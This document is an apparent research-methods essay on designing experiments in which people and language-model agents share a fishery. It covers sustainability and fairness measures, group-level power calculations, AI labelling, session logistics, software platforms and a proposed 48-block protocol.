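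On the usual lake, regrowth is greatest when 50 tons remain after fishing. The gap is the shortfall from that level, as a fraction of 50 tons. Five fishers who take 12 tons each leave 40, 20 and then 0 tons, so their gap averages 0.6 over the three months they play. A group that leaves 15 tons every month has a larger gap, 0.7, although its lake lasts indefinitely. Researchers should count the collapsed lake as empty for the rest of the year, which raises the first group's gap to 0.9 and ranks it below the second.

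An experiment that includes sudden losses of fish could add the resilience score from Commons Harvest. Either way, it should report the stock level throughout the run, because a long mild shortage and a short severe one can produce the same average gap.

### Welfare against a planner

A group that hardly fishes also has a reserve gap of 0, so the gap should be reported with a measure of welfare. One such measure is efficiency, the group's total catch divided by the most that a planner controlling every seat could catch.

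The planner's total depends on whether the players know when the game ends. If everyone knows that the lake closes after twelve months, the best plan is to take 50 tons a month for eleven months and all 100 in the last, for a total of 650. The common-pool game of Willis and colleagues has a similar optimum, in which everyone holds back until the final round and then empties the stock. Hiding the final month removes the incentive to empty the lake at the end and makes 600 tons the natural benchmark. Researchers should still report how much fish remains at the end.

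A planner also shows whether a group could have avoided depletion. In the energy simulation, the planner kept the gap at 0 in every setting. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated a second benchmark, in which each user looks after only their own supply. These users also preserved the reserve if they valued each round at 95 per cent of the one before, but at 90 per cent they drained it about as badly as the language models did in the hardest setting.

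Self-interest alone therefore doesn't explain the depletion. The models behaved as if they gave later rounds too little weight, but poor planning or a misunderstanding of regrowth would produce the same behavior. The benchmarks are approximate because they consider only users who contribute, save and request constant fractions.

### Who gets the harvest

Let *h*ₚ be the average catch per person and *h*ₐ the average catch per agent. The gap between seat types is *h*ₐ − *h*ₚ. If *h*₀ is the average catch in all-human groups, then *h*ₚ − *h*₀ is a person's average gain or loss from fishing with agents. The table applies these measures to a lake with three people and two agents.

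| Monthly catches | Average per member, 12 months | Equality score | Per person | Per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes 10 tons | 120 tons | 100% | 120 tons | 120 tons |
| People take 8, agents 13 | 120 tons | 88% | 96 tons | 156 tons |
| People take 12, agents 7 | 120 tons | 88% | 144 tons | 84 tons |

The lake stays full and the group's average is the same in every row. The last two rows also have the same equality score, but compared with equal catches, 72 tons shift from people to agents in one and from agents to people in the other.

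*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports an experiment in which groups of three divided 12 points in each of ten rounds. Any two players could agree on the split, and a player outside the deal earned nothing. All the players were people, but some appeared to the others on screen as AI.

In groups with both labels, players shown as AI earned 72.5p per round and those shown as human earned 87.9p. The midpoint, 80.2p, is almost the same as the 80.5p players earned in groups where everyone had a human label, so average earnings alone would not have shown the difference.

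Players shown as AI were in 83.5 per cent of final deals, compared with 88.2 per cent for the others, but about 71 per cent of the payoff gap between the two groups came from smaller payoffs in deals that included them. In a fishery with negotiated quotas, researchers should therefore record the quota each seat gets as well as whether it joined the deal.

Harvest and payoff can also differ, for example if players pay to fine each other, so an experiment should report both by seat type. If nobody owns the agents' fish, total catch overstates human welfare. In the table's middle row, the group catches 600 tons, but the people get only 288.

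### How people respond to the agents

The response measure is the change in people's catch for each extra ton the agents take. Suppose the agents' combined catch is *A*₁ in some groups and a larger amount, *A*₂, in others, and the people catch *P*₁ and *P*₂ in total. Then

response = (*P*₂ − *P*₁) / (*A*₂ − *A*₁).

On a full lake, a value of −1 means that people who were at the sustainable limit fully offset the agents' extra catch. A value of 0 means that people don't react, and a positive value means that they take more when the agents do. If two agents take 7 tons each in some groups and 13 each in others, their combined catch differs by 12 tons. If the three people take 32 tons in total beside the restrained agents and 26 beside the greedy ones, their catch is 6 tons lower with the greedy agents. The response is then −6/12, or −0.5, which means that people offset half of the agents' extra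 catch.

Researchers can't get this number reliably by watching people and language-model agents fish together. Both may cut back because the stock is falling, so their catches could fall together even if people weren't copying the agents. Scripted bots avoid part of this problem because the researcher decides what they take. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for language models in social games, records a related slope in a public goods game, which has no stock to affect the result.

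Even with bots, the stock soon differs between groups. If the people take 10 tons each in the first month, the next month starts with 100 tons in groups with restrained bots and 88 in groups with greedy ones. To hold the stock constant, researchers can ask each person in advance what they would take from an 80-ton lake if the bots had just taken 7, 10 or 13 tons each. The answers show how people react to the bots' catches, though people may turn out to be less accommodating than they planned.

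### Why the group is the unit of analysis

Five people fishing the same lake don't provide five independent observations, because each person's catch changes the stock the others face next month. The lake's survival or collapse is also a single outcome for the whole group.

In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) had people or AI agents revise statements about red meat and health in a network of 25 positions. The human-only condition used 200 people and the mixed condition used 100. Polarization, measured as the variance of opinions, ended at 0.45 in the human-only condition and 0.20 in the mixed one, but each condition had only one network.

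Gaubert and colleagues ran the AI-only condition 21 times, and its confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 between single networks. If the other kinds of network vary as much, a difference of 0.25 between two single networks is weak evidence that their conditions differ, however many people took part. Gaubert and colleagues present the results as preliminary and call for repeated runs. Chen and colleagues had the same problem in their description game, where the 127 participants formed only eight groups, one for each condition.

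A power calculation should therefore count groups. Suppose researchers want to tell a survival rate *p*₁ of 80 per cent from a rate *p*₂ of 50 per cent, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference in a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. If *p̄* is the average of the two rates, each arm (one version of the experiment) needs

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

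groups, which comes to 39. An exact test, which suits small samples better, would need about 45. With five seats, 39 groups require 195 people in the all-human arm but only 39 in an arm with four agents.

Both arms are equally informative about survival, but the all-human arm provides more information about people's catches. If the catches of people in the same group have a correlation of 0.3, the 195 people in that arm provide about as much information as 89 independent people. In the other arm, each person fishes with four agents, so the people are independent of one another, but there are only 39 of them. An experiment can therefore have enough groups to compare survival but too few people to measure precisely how people behave beside many agents.

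Some studies of AI teammates already plan their sample size by number of groups. *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025), which put AI agents into discussion groups of three, calculated that it needed 84 groups and analysed 92, with 212 people.

### Separating behaviour from identity

Four comparisons help to separate the effect of what agents do from the effect of people knowing that they are agents:

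| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model agents and scripted bots, both labelled "artificial player" | Label | Behaviour |
| One script, labelled "human" or "AI" | Behaviour | Label |
| People, shown to others as human or AI | Kind of player | Label |
| Language-model agents, with or without disclosure | Kind of player | What people know |

Mutzner and colleagues used one script under two labels. The bargaining experiment had people play every role, so they behaved more naturally than a script would. They didn't know which label the others saw for them, so they couldn't adjust to it. But after the first round they could react to how the others treated them, and only a script keeps behaviour completely constant.

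People may not believe false labels. Godazgar and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether they had doubted that the supposed AI players were AI, and 9.2 per cent said they had. When players aren't labelled, researchers need to know which ones people thought were AI. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration (2025)* had people work with AI teammates without telling them the teammates were AI, then asked them to classify each one as human, AI or "not sure".

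An agent's identity also includes who receives its earnings. In half the bargaining groups, participants read that the AI players might be acting for people. The earnings gap in those groups was 14.8p, compared with 16p when the AI players were described as independent. This small difference may be due to chance, but the test narrowly failed to rule out an effect large enough to matter. A fishery experiment could make ownership more concrete by paying each agent's earnings to an absent participant and telling all the players about it.

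### Running the sessions

Researchers must randomly assign people who are ready to play at the same time to groups with different mixes of people and agents. Otherwise a group's mix can depend on when people arrive, as it did in the two-road experiment. Ezaki and colleagues themselves recommend random allocation over several days. All-human and all-agent groups should run in the same sessions as mixed groups, because both the pool of volunteers and a company's online model can change over time.

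Players in every arm should see the same information and expect to play for the same length of time, unless the experiment is testing the effects of those conditions. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) varied both conditions in groups of language models with up to two bots that always contributed everything. Agents saw either each member's contribution or only the average, and expected either exactly ten rounds or an indefinite game.

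Agents' fast responses can reveal that they are not human or let them dominate a conversation. Software can collect the catches and reveal them together when a timer runs out, so that nobody knows who chose first. Chat is harder to control, because an agent can answer every message before anyone else has finished typing.

Groups with more people are also more likely to lose someone to dropout. If each person has a 5 per cent chance of leaving, an all-human group of five has a 23 per cent chance of losing someone, while a group with one person and four agents has a 5 per cent chance. Excluding incomplete groups would therefore remove a much larger share of the all-human groups, and the people in those that remained would be unusually patient. In the bargaining experiment, 233 people left before finishing the ten rounds, 149 of them because someone else in their group had dropped out.

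In a fishing game, people may leave because others overfish, so the main analysis should keep every group that started. A stand-in that follows a rule fixed in advance should replace anyone who leaves. A second analysis can exclude the groups that someone left. Bringing in a new person mid-game is less suitable because the newcomer inherits a stock that others have depleted.

Researchers also need to record each agent's exact model and settings, because the same model can behave very differently under different settings. Ezaki and colleagues logged the dated version of the model, its temperature (how random its answers are), its reasoning setting and the maximum length of an answer. In the energy simulation, more reasoning reduced Gemini's gap from 0.46 to 0.10 in the hardest condition but made no clear difference to GPT or Grok.

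### What existing platforms support

The open-source platform Deliberate Lab (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) can put people and language-model agents in the same live session. People can wait in a lobby before the researcher moves them into groups. The platform handles chat, surveys and payments, and it records the agents' inputs and responses. Its developers found that fast agents took over conversations, so they added a typing delay based on words per minute.

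The platform also helps researchers handle dropouts. Over twelve months of public use, they sent 527 attention checks, of which participants passed 395, and removed 393 participants. A stock that regrows would probably require programming a custom module, as an economics student did for a three-player negotiation. The standard modules require no programming.

*The Morality Game* (Stanley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes software of the same name for running more standardised experiments. Researchers can set up games without programming, and others can copy all of a study's settings with one button. Players have limited time to choose, and the software removes anyone who is inactive for too long. While others are choosing, players predict those choices. This would also be useful in a fishery experiment because it separates people's expectations from their responses.

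But this platform is poorly suited to the lake. It represents each game as a tree of choices that can't loop back, and it chooses each round's tree without regard to earlier harvests. If five fishers can each take any whole number of tons from 0 to 20, a single month has more than 4 million combinations of catches. The artificial players are programs that weigh their own and others' payoffs, not language models, and players can't yet chat.

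For now, a general tool such as oTree, which Godazgar and colleagues used, may be the simplest choice for a fishery without chat. It requires programming but doesn't restrict the rules of the game. Their study also shows why the server should do all the calculations. They let each participant's browser count down the value of a point, and discarded 133 rounds because device clocks were wrong.

### A protocol for a mixed fishery

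The following experiment tests whether replacing people with language-model agents changes how long the fish in a lake last and who gets them. It uses the five-seat GovSim lake, with the usual rules for regrowth and collapse. Each fisher can ask for 0 to 20 tons a month. If the requests exceed the stock, everyone gets the same fraction of their request. The game lasts twelve months, but players don't know this.

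Twelve people who have passed a test on the rules wait in a lobby. The software randomly divides them among the four kinds of group that include people, and starts an all-agent group at the same time. These five groups form a block, and the experiment runs 48 blocks over many days.

| Group | People | Artificial players | People needed for 48 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human | 5 | None | 240 |
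| Two agents | 3 | 2 language-model agents | 144 |
| Four agents | 1 | 4 language-model agents | 48 |
| Two bots | 3 | 2 scripted bots | 144 |
| All agents | 0 | 5 language-model agents | 0 |

The 576 people earn a fixed fee plus 5p per ton, so a sustainable year is worth £6. Each artificial player's catch earns money for an absent participant at the same rate, and everyone knows this. The agents receive the same rules and information as the people, and are told to earn as much as possible for their owner. Every screen and prompt shows the sustainable harvest for the month, so that poor arithmetic doesn't decide the result.

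In half the blocks, labels truthfully identify each seat as a person or an "artificial player", a term that covers both agents and bots. In the other half, players learn only that some groups in the study include artificial players. In all blocks, players have 45 seconds to choose, and the software then shows everyone the catches of all seats at the same time.

Each bot takes 7 per cent of the stock in half the blocks and 13 per cent in the other half, balanced across the two disclosure conditions. The response measure compares catches, as shares of the stock, between these halves. Before the first month, everyone answers the hypothetical questions about an 80-ton lake.

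If a person misses a choice, a stand-in takes 10 per cent of the stock for that seat. If the person misses two in a row, the stand-in keeps the seat for the rest of the game. The group stays in the main analysis.

Researchers should first run a pilot with human groups. Jusup and colleagues' forest game suggests that many people may fail to sustain a resource even without agents. If nearly every lake shared only by people collapses, adding agents can't lower the survival rate much. The researchers should adjust the regrowth rate until roughly four in five human groups succeed, then recalculate the sustainable harvest and keep the rules fixed from then on. They should also test several models and reasoning settings in all-agent groups, which need no human participants, and choose one dated model version for the main experiment.

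The two main tests compare survival in all-human groups with survival in two-agent groups and in four-agent groups, respectively. Because there are two tests, each uses a 2.5 per cent significance threshold. This raises the number of groups needed per arm from 39 to 47, and 48 allows an even split between the disclosure conditions. For each test, the researchers repeatedly shuffle the group-type labels within blocks and check how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the observed one.

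They also calculate the reserve gap, efficiency against 600 tons, the average catch and payoff per person and per agent, and the equality score. Each group contributes one value to each measure. The registered plan specifies these measures and the rule for stopping recruitment.

The main experiment has no chat, because chat would make silent bots and talking agents differ in more than how they fish. A follow-up can drop the bots and give the remaining groups a minute to talk after each month's catches, with a typing delay for the agents. Randomly assigning new groups to play with or without chat would show whether people and agents can agree on a limit and keep to it.
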